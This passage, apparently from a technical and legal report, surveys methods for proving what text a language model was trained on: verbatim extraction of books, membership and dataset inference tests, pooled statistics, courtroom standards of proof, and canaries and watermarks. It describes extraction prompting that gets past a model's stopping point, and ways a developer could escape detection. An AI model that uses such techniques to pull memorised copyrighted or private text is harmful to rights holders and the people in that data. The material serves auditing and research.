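| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 | $1.37 |

The settings differed between models, so the table is not a ranking. Harry Potter is also an extreme case. Most attempts across the four models recovered no more than 10% of a book, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced nearly all of *1984*, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby* too. Even the 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones* that Grok 3 reproduced came to about 3,700 words.

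A long match is strong evidence of inclusion because a model that had not trained on the text would almost never produce it by chance. Even if such a model guessed each next word of a novel correctly half the time, its chance of getting 100 words in a row right would be about 1 in 10³⁰. This reasoning fails for predictable text, such as a standard legal clause, and for text that the model can look up or that the tester has put in the prompt. Ahmed and colleagues claim that a whole book was in the training data only for the four books that Claude reproduced almost completely. For the rest, they claim only that the recovered passages were, though a passage may be enough for a claimant in a copyright case.

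Failure to extract a text from a model is almost no evidence that the model wasn't trained on it. As a control, the researchers tried a novel published on 31 July 2025, after all four models' cutoffs, and none of the models could continue its opening. But none could continue *The Duchess War* either, a 2012 novel that may well have been used in training, since it is in Books3, a collection of pirated books found in several common training datasets.

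A model can also fail to recite a text it has memorised. GPT-4.1 stopped at the end of the first chapter of Harry Potter, but the researchers could extract more text by prompting it with the start of other chapters. Refusals, output filters and the choice of settings reduce what a tester recovers, though membership tests can detect some traces that recitation misses.

### The amount of data

Estimates of scale are much less precise. One approach starts from computing power. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight for each token, so if C is the total number of operations and N the number of weights used for each token, the number of tokens D is about

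D ≈ C / 6N

For a closed model, outsiders usually have to estimate both C and N. They can estimate C from the developer's chips and the length of the run. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) proposes estimating N from how many facts the model can recall. If an outsider puts C at 10²⁶ and N at one trillion, the formula gives 17 trillion tokens. But if each estimate could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, the true figure could be anywhere from 2 trillion to 150 trillion. That is too wide to tell whether the developer chose the correct range on the EU form, where the top range starts at 10 trillion. The formula also counts a text again each time the model trains on it, so it gives the number of tokens processed, not the size of the dataset.

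Another approach is to count distinct memorised passages. Nasr and colleagues generated a billion tokens from each of nine open models, counted the different 50-token passages that matched known text, and extrapolated to a lower bound on how many each model had memorised. When they generated 500 times more text from GPT-Neo 6B, they found over 30 million passages, nearly ten times their lower bound. At four bytes a token, these passages come to about 6 gigabytes, less than 1% of the 800-gigabyte Pile on which the model was trained. An outsider who doesn't know what fraction a model memorises can use the count only as a minimum for the size of its training data.

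The last approach estimates the most a model could memorise. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on random data, which contains no patterns to learn, so any improvement in predicting it had to come from memorisation. The total amount memorised rose with dataset size, then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) got about 0.8 bits with a similar method, and *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* puts the published range at 2 to 4. Such figures can also be too low. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026), which measured small add-on modules for models, notes that training may stop before a module is full and that its measure ignores sequences the module has only partly learned.

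At 3.6 bits per weight, the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 could memorise about 3 gigabytes, a tiny part of its training data. This capacity limits how much the model can retain, but not how much data a developer can train it on. Two models of the same size, trained on 20 and 200 terabytes, could have the same capacity. Because a larger dataset spreads that capacity over more text, an outsider could in principle estimate a dataset's size by measuring how weakly the model retains a typical text. But repetition and training order also affect retention, and the outsider would need the training records to separate their effects from the effect of dataset size.

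## Membership inference and dataset inference

Training on a document may leave a trace in the model's loss, even if the model never reproduces the document. Membership inference is a statistical test for this trace using a single record, such as one article. Dataset inference pools the evidence from many records to judge whether the model was trained on the collection they come from.

### The loss test

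For a text x of n tokens, a language model's loss is

ℓ(x) = −(1/n) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

where p is the probability that the model gives each token after processing the ones before it. The simplest membership test, which Carlini and colleagues tried on pictures, flags x as training data if ℓ(x) is below a fixed threshold.

This test is weak because the loss depends far more on how predictable the text is than on whether the developer used it. A standard software licence has a low loss in almost any model, and an eccentric poem has a high one. Researchers have tried several corrections that need little compute, such as subtracting another model's loss on the same text, dividing the loss by the text's compressed size, or comparing the loss with that of slightly altered copies. Min-K%, a widely used test, averages the loss over only the tokens with the lowest predicted probabilities.

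### The likelihood-ratio test

Carlini and colleagues proposed a stronger correction, the Likelihood Ratio Attack, or LiRA. It sets a separate standard for each text, based on the losses of similar models trained with and without that text. Researchers call membership inference tests attacks because they come from privacy research, where the tester may be trying to find out whether a hospital's data included a particular patient.

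The verifier first trains many reference models that resemble the model under investigation in design and data. Half of them train on data that includes x, and half on data that does not. The verifier then measures the loss of x in every reference model and fits one normal curve to the losses from each half. The score is the ratio of the two curves' heights at the loss that x has in the investigated model:

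Λ(x) = p_in(ℓ(x)) / p_out(ℓ(x))

A ratio well above 1 is evidence that the developer used the text. Suppose a passage from a novel has an average loss of 2.0 in the models trained on it and 2.2 in the others, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in both groups. If its loss in the investigated model is 2.0, the ratio is about 7.4. A software licence might average 0.50 in the models trained on it and 0.51 in the others, with the same standard deviation. If its loss in the investigated model is 0.50, the ratio is about 1.005. The licence has a much lower loss than the novel, but that loss provides almost no evidence about whether the developer trained on it.

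Carlini and colleagues found LiRA ten times as powerful as earlier tests at low false positive rates. However, it usually needs dozens of reference models, a requirement that *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026) calls prohibitive for large modern models. The verifier also has to know roughly how the developer built the model and what kind of data it used. A version that needs less compute uses only reference models trained without the text and checks whether the investigated model's loss on the text is unusually low by comparison.

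*Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) found that LiRA's flags were much less reliable when developers had taken ordinary steps against overfitting and when few of the candidate records were in the training data. It recommends using LiRA to rank records by risk, but warns that the records at the very top of the ranking change from one run to the next.

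### Early results on language models

Researchers usually summarise a membership test by its AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen member (a text used in training) scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member. An AUC of 0.5 means the test does no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 means it separates the two groups perfectly.

Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, ran five low-compute tests on Pythia, a family of open models trained on the Pile. The models had from 160 million to 12 billion weights. The Pile's creators had kept part of each source out of training, so the researchers could take members and non-members from the same sources. They used passages of up to 200 words. No test reached an AUC of 0.6 on any source except computer code from GitHub. On a sample of the whole Pile, the highest AUC for the largest model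 was 0.558.

Earlier studies had reported AUCs above 0.7 on language models. Their authors had no list of the training data, so they took texts from before the model's cutoff date as members and texts from after it as non-members. Duan and colleagues tried the same approach with Wikipedia. They took members from before March 2020 and non-members from articles created in August 2023 or later, and the scores for the 12-billion-weight model rose sharply:

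| Test | AUC, members and non-members from the same period | AUC, non-members from after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.516 | 0.680 |
| Loss minus another model's loss | 0.579 | 0.796 |
| Min-K% | 0.517 | 0.719 |
| Loss divided by compressed size | 0.524 | 0.607 |
| Comparison with altered copies | 0.520 | 0.626 |

New articles contain new names, events and turns of phrase, which a model trained on older text predicts badly. The tests mostly detected this difference in date.

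*LLM Dataset Inference* (Maini, Jia and colleagues, 2024) confirmed this by comparing older Wikipedia text that Pythia's developers had held out of training with articles written after 2023. The model had trained on neither group, so a sound test should have scored about 0.5. Min-K% scored 0.7 and labelled the older text as training data.

A difference in subject matter or phrasing has the same effect. When Duan and colleagues kept only non-members that shared few seven-word sequences with the Pile, the AUC of Min-K% on medical papers rose from 0.512 to 0.792. Newer benchmarks, such as *OLMo-Detect* (2026), are designed to control for these differences.

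### Tests that use only the model's answers

*The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (Hallinan, Jung and colleagues, 2025) presents a test for models that return only text. The tester gives the model the first half of a document and asks it to write the rest, usually 50 times. The test measures how much of the real second half consists of word sequences that also appear in each attempt, then combines the 50 results, for example by taking the highest. A document with a high score was probably in the training data. Unlike the extraction tests described earlier, this test gives partial credit for short matches, so it can score documents that the model never reproduces word for word.

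On excerpts from books, the test reached AUCs of 0.84 to 0.91 for three versions of GPT-3.5. But the members were famous works and the non-members were books published after 2023, so the test may partly have measured a book's fame or publication date. On a Wikipedia benchmark with the same weakness, its AUC was 0.84 for GPT-4 and 0.83 for GPT-4o.

Hallinan and colleagues then built a harder benchmark from two versions of the same Wikipedia summaries, one from the end of 2016 and one from 2024 or later. The subjects were therefore the same, but the dates still differed. GPT-4's score fell to 0.57 and GPT-4o's to 0.55, and no model scored above 0.64. These figures are rough because even the harder benchmark still relies on the assumption that OpenAI trained on the older versions.

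### Tests with many reference models

The early results left open whether the tests were too crude or whether training on a text leaves too faint a trace to detect. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) addressed this by running LiRA at a scale that nobody had tried on language models. The team trained more than 4,000 models, with 10 million to 1 billion weights, on C4, a public collection of web text. In each experiment, they trained every model on a different random half of the same pool of texts. Each text was therefore a member for about half the models, and members and non-members did not differ systematically in date or topic.

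With 128 reference models and one pass through the data, the AUC ranged from 0.55 to 0.70 depending on the model's size, and was only 0.553 for the largest model. Doubling the number of reference models to 256 improved the result by just 0.2%, so more computing would have added little. Better tests find a signal that tests using less computing miss, but it remains weak.

LiRA was also unreliable on the texts it scored highest. Of the top 1,000 for a model with 140 million weights, 713 were members, so 29% would have been false positives. Extracting the texts from the model could not have checked these results. Hayes and colleagues estimated that even the most easily extracted of the 713 members would take about 230,000 attempts.

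They describe their results as an upper bound on what tests that use less compute could achieve in the same setting. The figures can't simply be extrapolated to commercial models, which are far larger and train on far more text, because the AUC in these experiments neither rose nor fell steadily with model size.

### Why one pass leaves a weak signal

Developers usually pass through most of their pre-training data about once. When the model trains on x, the step moves the weights by −η∇ℓ(x), and to a first approximation this lowers the loss on x by

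η‖∇ℓ(x)‖²

The same step also changes the loss on any other text y by about −η∇ℓ(x)·∇ℓ(y). If x and y are similar, their gradients point in similar directions and the model improves on y almost as much as on x. A membership test can detect only the improvement specific to x, which is small because η is small, and later steps on other texts gradually erase it. The more data a model trains on, the more its improvement comes from patterns that members and non-members share.

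Experiments support this account. Hayes and colleagues found that texts from late in training were easier to identify than texts from early on. They also trained one model for a single pass on a full dataset and another for two passes on half of it, so that both processed the same number of tokens. The AUC was 0.620 for the first model and 0.744 for the second. For a larger model trained for ten passes, it was 0.797. Duan and colleagues found that, after an early peak, the tests generally became less accurate as Pythia processed more of the Pile, even when they tested only recently used texts.

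Non-members can also look like members because different texts share ordinary phrases. In the Pile, on average 41% of the seven-word sequences in a held-out medical passage also occur in the training data. Conversely, members can look like non-members when the verifier's copy differs slightly from the one the developer used. Duan and colleagues replaced 5% of the tokens in training passages from arXiv, a site for scientific papers, with similar ones. A threshold that flagged 10% of true non-members flagged only 4% of these altered members. A publisher that tests a final edition might therefore miss a developer's use of an earlier one.

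Fine-tuning data leaves a stronger trace because the datasets are smaller and developers often train on them several times. Hallinan and colleagues tested membership inference on TÜLU, a family of models whose developers published their fine-tuning data. The loss test reached AUCs of 0.77 to 0.92, and their own test, which uses only the model's answers, reached 0.72 to 0.85. The non-members came from datasets that the developers had considered but not used, so differences between the datasets may explain part of these scores. *WildTrace* (2026) evaluates such tests on post-training data at a larger and more realistic scale.

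### Dataset inference

A rights holder often has many documents to test. If each one gives slightly better evidence than a coin toss, a verifier can add the evidence up. Maini and colleagues describe how this could work in a dispute between a novelist and a developer:

1. The novelist supplies passages that she suspects the developer used, along with a control set that it cannot have used, such as unpublished drafts.
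2. A neutral expert with access to the model's loss divides each set in two. For every passage in the first halves, the expert computes 52 membership scores, including the loss and Min-K%.
3. The expert fits a formula that gives the most weight to the scores that best separate the suspect passages from the control passages. This step is needed because no single score works well for every kind of text.
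4. The expert applies the formula to the second halves and tests whether the average score of the suspect passages differs from that of the controls by more than chance would explain.

The result is a p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least that large if the developer had not used the passages. The last two steps use separate halves so that the formula isn't fitted to accidental features of the passages the expert then relies on.

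Maini and colleagues tested the method on the 12-billion-weight Pythia model with 1,000 texts from each of 20 parts of the Pile. The p-values were below 0.1 for all 20 parts, often far below. For more than half of the parts, about 100 texts were enough. The method worked better on larger models and worse on models trained on deduplicated data. To check for false positives, they compared held-out texts with other held-out texts from the same part, and the p-value was above 0.1 every time.

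This is a much better record than membership inference has, but 20 correct results are too few to establish a low false positive rate. If the true rate were as high as 14%, the method would pass all 20 checks about 5% of the time.

Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, measured how much pooling helps at different scales. They split long documents into paragraphs that fit the model's input limit, combined ten membership scores for each paragraph, and compared the paragraphs with known non-members. These are the AUCs for a Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights:

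| Amount of text | arXiv papers | Hacker News discussions | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence (43 tokens on average) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Paragraph (up to 2,048 tokens) | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Document | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Collection of 500 documents | 0.94 | 0.71 | 0.84 |

Pooling works only if the individual scores contain some signal. Puerto and colleagues put the minimum at a paragraph AUC of about 0.51. Collections of 500 documents scored 0.50 for GitHub code and 0.55 for both court documents and general web pages. The web page result matters most because web pages are the closest to what developers collect in bulk. Results varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.34 for Hacker News.

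Two features of the design make the method look better than it is. The researchers had only about 4,800 held-out arXiv papers, so their 1,000 non-member collections of 500 papers overlapped heavily. They also tuned the combination of scores on 1,000 passages that they knew the developer had used. An outsider testing a closed model would have to find such passages another way, perhaps in a public dataset that the developer named in its EU summary.

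The method did better after further training. When Puerto and colleagues trained a smaller Pythia model on additional Wikipedia text for four passes, the AUC for collections of 500 documents rose to 0.997. For a model fine-tuned on question-answering data, the AUC was 0.993 for collections of 20 questions.

### How many documents a pooled test needs

A simple calculation gives the number of documents needed under ideal conditions. Suppose that the scores of non-members follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that the scores of members follow the same distribution shifted up by δ. The AUC for one document is then Φ(δ/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so

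δ = √2 · Φ⁻¹(AUC)

For an AUC of 0.52, δ is about 0.071. If a verifier applied this test to single documents, with a threshold that flags 0.1% of non-members, the test would flag about 0.13% of members, making it almost useless for this purpose.

The average score of n independent documents has a standard deviation of only 1/√n. To keep the false positive rate at 0.1%, the verifier flags the collection if its average is above 3.09/√n. To catch 90% of the collections that the developer used, δ must exceed this threshold by another 1.28/√n. Solving for n gives

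n = ((3.09 + 1.28) / δ)² ≈ 3,800

The number falls quickly as the test for each document improves:

| AUC for one document | Independent documents needed |
|---|---|
| 0.51 | 15,200 |
| 0.52 | 3,800 |
| 0.55 | 600 |
| 0.60 | 150 |
| 0.70 | 35 |

A newspaper with a large archive could supply 3,800 articles. A novelist could reach that number only by cutting her books into passages, which would not be independent. If her style is a little easier to predict than average, all her passages will score slightly better. If such shared features account for just 1% of the variance in scores, the standard deviation of the average never falls below 0.1, however many passages she adds. With an AUC of 0.52, the test would then catch fewer than 1% of the authors whose work the developer used.

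The calculation also assumes that the verifier knows how non-members score. In practice the verifier has to estimate this from a control set. With a control set as large as the suspect set, each would need 7,600 documents.

A biased control set is worse than a small one. If the suspect documents score 0.071 higher than the controls for some other reason, such as an earlier date, the test will flag 90% of collections that the developer never used, and adding documents will raise that rate. In Duan and colleagues' Wikipedia experiment, the difference in date affected the loss test more than ten times as much as membership did, if the scores were roughly normal. Even an author's drafts may be a poor control, since editing could make the published text more predictable. Some researchers doubt that anyone can find a good enough control set for a real model, though a rights holder can create one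 by planting random marks before publication.

Real scores also don't fit the normal model perfectly. If single Wikipedia articles have an AUC of 0.56, the formula gives a pooled AUC of at least 0.99 for collections of 500 independent articles, but Puerto and colleagues measured 0.84. They suspect that the scores are not normally distributed, because a rank-based test did slightly better on most sources. Some dependence between documents could also lower the pooled AUC.

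Another obstacle is that the method needs access to the model's loss, which Maini and colleagues suggest a court or similar authority could obtain. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) describes a version that uses only the model's answers, but it isn't suited to cases where the developer trained on fewer than half of the documents. Any pooled test is weaker when the developer used only part of a collection. If it used half, the average shift halves and the verifier needs four times as many documents, or 15,200 at an AUC of 0.52. If it used a tenth, the verifier needs 380,000. A developer that trained on a small part of a forbidden collection could therefore easily escape detection.

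## Membership evidence when the developer disputes it

Researchers who evaluate a membership test usually know which texts the developer used, so they can count the test's mistakes. In a dispute, only the developer knows which texts it used, and it has an incentive to contest the accuser's error rate. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argued in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that an accuser cannot settle this dispute with a membership test, however good such tests become.

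### Why an outsider cannot measure the false positive rate

Suppose a newspaper finds that a model has a low loss on one of its articles. This counts against the developer only if a model trained without the article would rarely have such a low loss. Zhang and colleagues make this precise by imagining that the developer collects a dataset D that includes the article x, and then tosses a coin. On heads it deletes x and trains on the rest, D₀. On tails it trains on all of D. The accuser has to refute the null hypothesis, which is that the coin came up heads. If the accuser flags x whenever a score T, such as the loss, falls within some range S, the false positive rate is

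FPR = Pr[T(f, x) ∈ S], taken over models f trained on D₀

To estimate this rate for a fixed article, the accuser would have to train many models on D₀ and count how often the test still flags the article. An outsider cannot do this because it does not know what else is in D, the developer keeps its training methods secret, and each extra model could cost as much as the original. Unless the accuser has that estimate, the developer can always reply that any model would have had a low loss on the article.

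Accusers usually estimate a membership test's false positive rate by counting how often it flags texts that the developer cannot have used, such as articles published after the training cutoff. This estimate can be wrong for the disputed article, because the rate the accuser needs is how often the test would flag that article in models trained without it. Suppose the test flags texts with low loss, and half of all models trained without the article would have a low loss on it, but none would have a low loss on newer articles. The accuser would measure a false positive rate of zero, while the true rate for this article is 50%.

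Newer articles also differ in names and topics, which distorted the early studies' results. One remedy is to compare texts from just before the cutoff with texts from just after it. This helps only owners who published in that short window, and the developer may have collected the source years before its latest data. Texts from just before the cutoff also had little time to spread across the web, so the model is less likely to have memorised them.

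Maini and colleagues suggested using the author's unpublished drafts instead. Zhang and colleagues object that editing makes drafts differ from the published text, and that publishing a text changes what other people write. They imagine that J.K. Rowling chose her hero's name at random and could equally have called him Leo Osborne. A model trained on Wikipedia but on none of the novels would still assign a higher probability to "Harry Potter", because so many pages discuss him. Measuring the false positive rate fairly would require changing the name to Leo Osborne on every such page and training the model again.

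### Evidence that avoids the objection

Zhang and colleagues accept evidence whose false positive rate an accuser can bound without training another model. One kind is a random mark. A news site could add a random nine-digit number to each article before publishing it, and later rank the model's loss on the real number among its losses on all the numbers the site could have drawn. If the developer did not train on the number, the model does not depend on the draw, so the chance that the real number ranks among the k lowest of N candidates is at most k/N, whatever the developer's data and methods. The number also has to be meaningless, so that nobody repeats it elsewhere.

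Data watermarks work for a similar reason. The owner uses a secret random key to shift word choices across many documents, and can calculate how often chance alone would produce the same pattern in a model's output.

Verbatim reconstruction can be evidence of membership even without a random draw, because a model is very unlikely to recite a long passage by chance. If the accuser tries P prompts, and each has U roughly equally likely continuations, the false positive rate is at most about P/U. Short prompts keep P small, and long, unpredictable passages make U enormous. Nobody can count U exactly, so this is a strong informal argument rather than a calculated error rate.

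Many owners cannot use these methods. Random marks and watermarks must be in the text before the developer collects it, and models reproduce few works at length. If a novelist's book was unmarked and the model does not reproduce it at length, the only tests left are the kind that the objection rules out.

### Attempts to answer the objection

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, supplied the missing comparison model for one case. The Allen Institute for AI had published the data, data order and starting checkpoint for the last 50 billion tokens of OLMo 2 1B's training before post-training. The researchers re-ran this stage with extra documents. They prepared 7,814 pairs of documents, nearly all real texts, matched for source, length and difficulty, and tossed a coin to decide which document of each pair to insert. The comparison model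 was the institute's own, trained on the same sequence without the insertions.

The model's probability rose more for the inserted document than for its partner in 85% of the 4,832 pairs that were new to the model and whose chosen document was inserted once. But at a 1% false positive rate, the test detected 3.8% of the inserted documents, or 8.8% after a correction for the noise in each document's score. The effect of training varied so much between documents that it rarely identified a particular one. The test did better on short posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, detecting 52% when the researchers set the threshold using other posts from the same site. It also detected about 79% of papers inserted eight times, though that figure is based on only about 100 pairs.

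Collections were much easier to detect. With 13 matched pairs, a pooled test detected training 80% of the time at a 5% false positive rate. To match that, it needed 14 pairs when the comparison model was trained on the same data in a different random order, and 87 when the only comparison was the checkpoint from before the stage began. Since the comparison model does not have to be exact, an expert with the developer's data and recipe could probably train a usable one for a late stage of training. An outsider who has to guess the data mix would do worse, and a test with a 5% false positive rate would still wrongly flag one innocent developer in twenty.

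The experiment also confirmed part of the objection. arXiv papers that neither model had trained on became easier for the new model to predict, by 0.042 in log-probability per token, apparently because most of the inserted text was other arXiv papers. Training on a paper itself added only 0.023. When Banaei and colleagues compared 13 unseen arXiv papers with unseen StackExchange posts, the test wrongly flagged the papers more than 99.9% of the time.

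*Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks* (Even, Berenfeld and colleagues, 2026) treats membership testing like a medical trial in which training on a text is the treatment. A developer either used a text or did not, so researchers can't observe the effect on a single text, only an average over many. When the comparison texts differ from the suspect texts, the method gives more weight to those most like the suspect texts. The researchers fine-tuned a small model on titles of White House press statements from the Biden administration and compared them with titles from Trump's second term. The weighting lowered the test's AUC from above 0.95 to about 0.6, close to the result when the comparison used Biden titles that were not in the training data. On the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, the weighting removed most of the apparent signal for arXiv, GitHub and medical papers.

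This correction helps researchers avoid exaggerated results, but it is not enough to support an accusation. It requires comparison texts that overlap in kind with the suspect ones, and texts the evaluator already knows the developer used. It also gives an average error rate, which may differ greatly from the rate for the one book in dispute.

The method in *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) is designed instead to limit the share of identified texts that were not in the training data. It compares each candidate's score with those of n texts that the developer cannot have used. If c of them look at least as much like training data as the candidate, its p-value is (1 + c)/(n + 1). A standard multiple-testing procedure then selects which candidates to identify as training data. In one experiment with a target of 5% wrong identifications,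 the actual share was 4.9%. *Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2025) offers the same kind of guarantee.

Liu's guarantee assumes that the known unused texts resemble the unused candidates. This held in the experiments because the researchers split each benchmark at random. For a real dispute, they suggest using private documents or texts from after the training cutoff, both of which Zhang and colleagues reject as substitutes. The method also misses most of the used texts when the error limit is strict. On a 20-billion-parameter model, it identified 86% of them when up to half of the texts it flagged could be unused, but under 6% when the limit was a tenth.

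### Other explanations for a positive result

A developer can accept a test's result but argue that the text came from another source, as the Wikipedia articles in FalconRW's training data did. This argument could defeat a claim that the developer scraped a particular website. It is much weaker against a claim that the developer copied the text, because the developer concedes that the model trained on those words.

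The developer may also say that the model learned about the work from other people's writing. Authors who sued OpenAI pointed out that ChatGPT could summarise their books, but Zhang and colleagues note that a model could learn to do this from the books' Wikipedia pages. Passages that reviewers and fans never quote are better evidence. *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025) describes a similar problem with personal data. A test may show that the data included a record matching everything the accuser knows about a neighbour, but unless the data covers the whole population, the record could belong to someone else with the same details.

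The developer may instead say that the model generalised from similar texts. The arXiv result shows that such generalisation can have a larger effect than training on the document itself. The best answer is a comparison set of texts from the same field and period that the developer did not use, but a rights holder will often struggle to find one.

Finally, the developer may say the match arose because it trained its model on the output of an earlier model that was trained on the disputed data. This explanation is harder to dismiss now that developers disclose synthetic data among their sources. It does not help a company that trained both models, because the accuser can ask how the disputed data got into the earlier one.

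### What weakens a test

Most membership tests need the probabilities that a model gives to each token, and the developer of a closed model can withhold them. An accuser then has to use weaker tests that rely only on the model's answers.

Rewriting the data also weakens the evidence, because the tests detect traces of particular wording. Even when Banaei and colleagues changed only the format, inserting papers as LaTeX source and scoring text extracted from the PDFs, only about 35% of the effect remained. A paraphrase would probably leave less, because it changes the words themselves. Ordinary post-training, however, preserved 89% of the average effect, so it offers a developer little protection.

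Differentially private training limits how much any single record can change the finished model, and so caps every membership test. If ε and δ measure the strength of the protection, with smaller values meaning more, then for a single record

TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ

If a model is trained with differential privacy at ε = 1 and a negligible δ, a test with a 1% false positive rate can catch at most 2.7% of the records used. A result above this limit is a sign that the evaluation is faulty. Even and colleagues got such a result when they used mismatched comparison data, and their correction brought it back within the limit. Developers can have ordinary reasons for all of these choices, including their users' privacy, so none of them is evidence of concealment.

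### Turning a flag into a probability

Suppose a test has a true positive rate of 10% and a false positive rate of 1%. It flags texts the developer trained on ten times as often as texts it didn't, so a flag makes the odds that the developer trained on a text ten times higher. If the accuser picked the text from a pool in which the developer trained on 1% of the texts, a flag raises the probability from 1% to about 9%. If the probability was already 50% because of other evidence, a flag raises it to about 91%.

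The result also depends on the false positive rate, which is the number in dispute. The table shows the probability after a flag, with the true positive rate held at 10%:

| Probability before the flag | False positive rate 1% | False positive rate 5% | False positive rate 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 2% | 1% |
| 10% | 53% | 18% | 10% |
| 50% | 91% | 67% | 50% |

If a membership test actually has a 10% false positive rate, a flag from it is weak evidence that the developer trained on the text. The developer can therefore challenge the flag without proving that it left the text out, by showing that the accuser's comparison texts could have understated the false positive rate.

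When a publisher searches a large pool of texts, over half its accusations can be false even with a much better test. Liu and colleagues give the example of a million candidates, of which the developer used 1,000, and a test with a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 0.1%. The test would correctly flag 800 texts and wrongly flag 999. A publisher can reduce the share of false accusations by first narrowing its catalogue with other evidence, such as server logs showing which pages the developer's crawler copied.

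### Standards of proof

In most civil cases, English courts decide disputed facts on the balance of probabilities, which means a fact must be more likely than not. American courts call the equivalent standard the preponderance of the evidence. A flag that makes the odds that the developer used the work ten times higher meets this standard if the probability beforehand was above one in eleven, or about 9%. But judges seldom calculate this way, and courts have often been reluctant to hold a defendant liable on statistics without evidence specific to the case. A p-value of 5% does not mean a 95% chance that the developer used the work, because it doesn't account for the probability beforehand.

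A court may exclude the expert who presents the membership evidence. In American federal courts, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires the party offering an expert to show that the method is probably reliable and that the expert has applied it reliably. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court listed factors that judges may consider, including whether the method can be tested, its known or potential error rate, and whether specialists accept it. A membership test has a measured error rate on open models, but Zhang and colleagues object that this rate does not carry over to the closed model in dispute. A random mark meets the requirement far better because its error rate can be calculated from the random draw. English civil courts also control expert evidence, but their judges more often admit a doubtful method and give it little weight.

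A court can also order the developer to disclose its training records, and searching them could replace the statistical test. The claimant can get such an order before proving its case. Under Article 6 of the EU's 2004 directive on enforcing intellectual property rights, a claimant who has presented reasonably available evidence to support its claim can ask the court to make its opponent produce evidence that it controls, subject to the protection of confidential information. In American courts, discovery depends mainly on whether the material is relevant and the burden of producing it is proportionate. Membership evidence too weak to win a case may therefore still help a claimant get the records that decide it.

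Disclosure settles the dispute only if the records are complete and genuine, and a developer may have deleted some. In American federal courts, a judge can tell a jury to presume that lost electronic records were unfavourable to the party that lost them, but only if that party meant to deprive its opponent of them. If a developer discarded its data in the ordinary course of business, the claimant may have to rely on the statistical test.

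## Canaries, data watermarks and copyright traps

A data owner can mark data before releasing it, using a canary (a unique random string) or a data watermark (a hidden random pattern spread across many documents). The owner picks the mark at random from a large set of candidates and keeps the others secret. The unused candidates later show how the model treats marks it was not trained on, a comparison that most membership tests lack.

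### The ranking test

Suppose the news site in the earlier example adds a random code to its articles and keeps N other codes drawn in the same way. It later ranks all N + 1 codes by the model's loss, from lowest to highest. If the developer did not train on the articles, the published code is equally likely to land at any rank, so the chance that it comes first is

p = 1/(N + 1)

and the chance that it ranks r-th or better is r/(N + 1). With 999 unused codes, first place gives a p-value of 0.001 and fifth place gives 0.005. Some codes may have a low loss for reasons unrelated to training, such as a run of repeated digits. The p-value already allows for this, because the random draw is no more likely to pick one of those codes than any other.

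The calculation assumes that the site drew the code before the developer collected the articles. A dishonest owner could try thousands of strings on the finished model, pick one with a low loss, and claim to have published it all along. The site can rule this out by depositing a hash of the code and of the candidate list with a third party before publication. It should also keep the unused codes off the web, because training on the whole list would erase the difference in loss that the test measures.

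### Exposure

Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, used planted strings to measure how readily models memorise private text. They defined a string's exposure, in bits, as

exposure = log₂ |R| − log₂ rank

where |R| is the number of candidates and rank is the string's place among them. In one experiment they added the sentence "The random number is 281265017" to a small collection of news articles. Nine digits allow a billion candidates, and log₂ of a billion is about 30. After training, the model gave the planted number a higher probability than any of the others, so its exposure was about 30 bits. At rank 1,000 the exposure would have been about 20 bits. A string that the model never trained on typically ranks near the middle, which gives about 1 bit.

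Exposure is another way to write the p-value from the ranking test. An exposure of e bits means that a random candidate would have a loss as low as the canary's with probability 2⁻ᵉ, so 10 bits corresponds to about one in a thousand. Computing a billion losses is slow, so Carlini and colleagues also estimated exposure by fitting a curve to a sample. The fitted curve can give values above the true maximum, so an owner who needs a defensible error rate should count ranks within the sample instead. With a sample of a million candidates, the highest exposure this method can give is about 20 bits.

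The test can succeed even when extraction fails. Carlini and colleagues planted random phrases in the training data of Smart Compose, Google's tool for completing sentences in emails. Phrases inserted only a few times left no measurable trace. A phrase inserted 10,000 times reached an exposure of 10 bits, far too little to extract it from the model, but enough for a p-value of about 0.001. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) ranks planted codes in fine-tuned models because ranking can reveal a slight rise in a code's probability even when the model never produces the code.

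### Strings in benchmark files

Benchmarks are sets of questions for testing models, and a score means little if the developer trained the model on the answers. Some benchmarks, including the large collection BIG-bench, include a long random string in their files. A developer can search for the string and remove the files before training. A tester can later check whether a model has learned the string, which should not happen if the developer removed the files.

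These strings are weaker evidence than a secret code because they are public. People quote them in articles and software, so a model may be able to reproduce the string without having trained on the benchmark. The questions also circulate on websites without the string, and a developer could delete the string and keep the questions.

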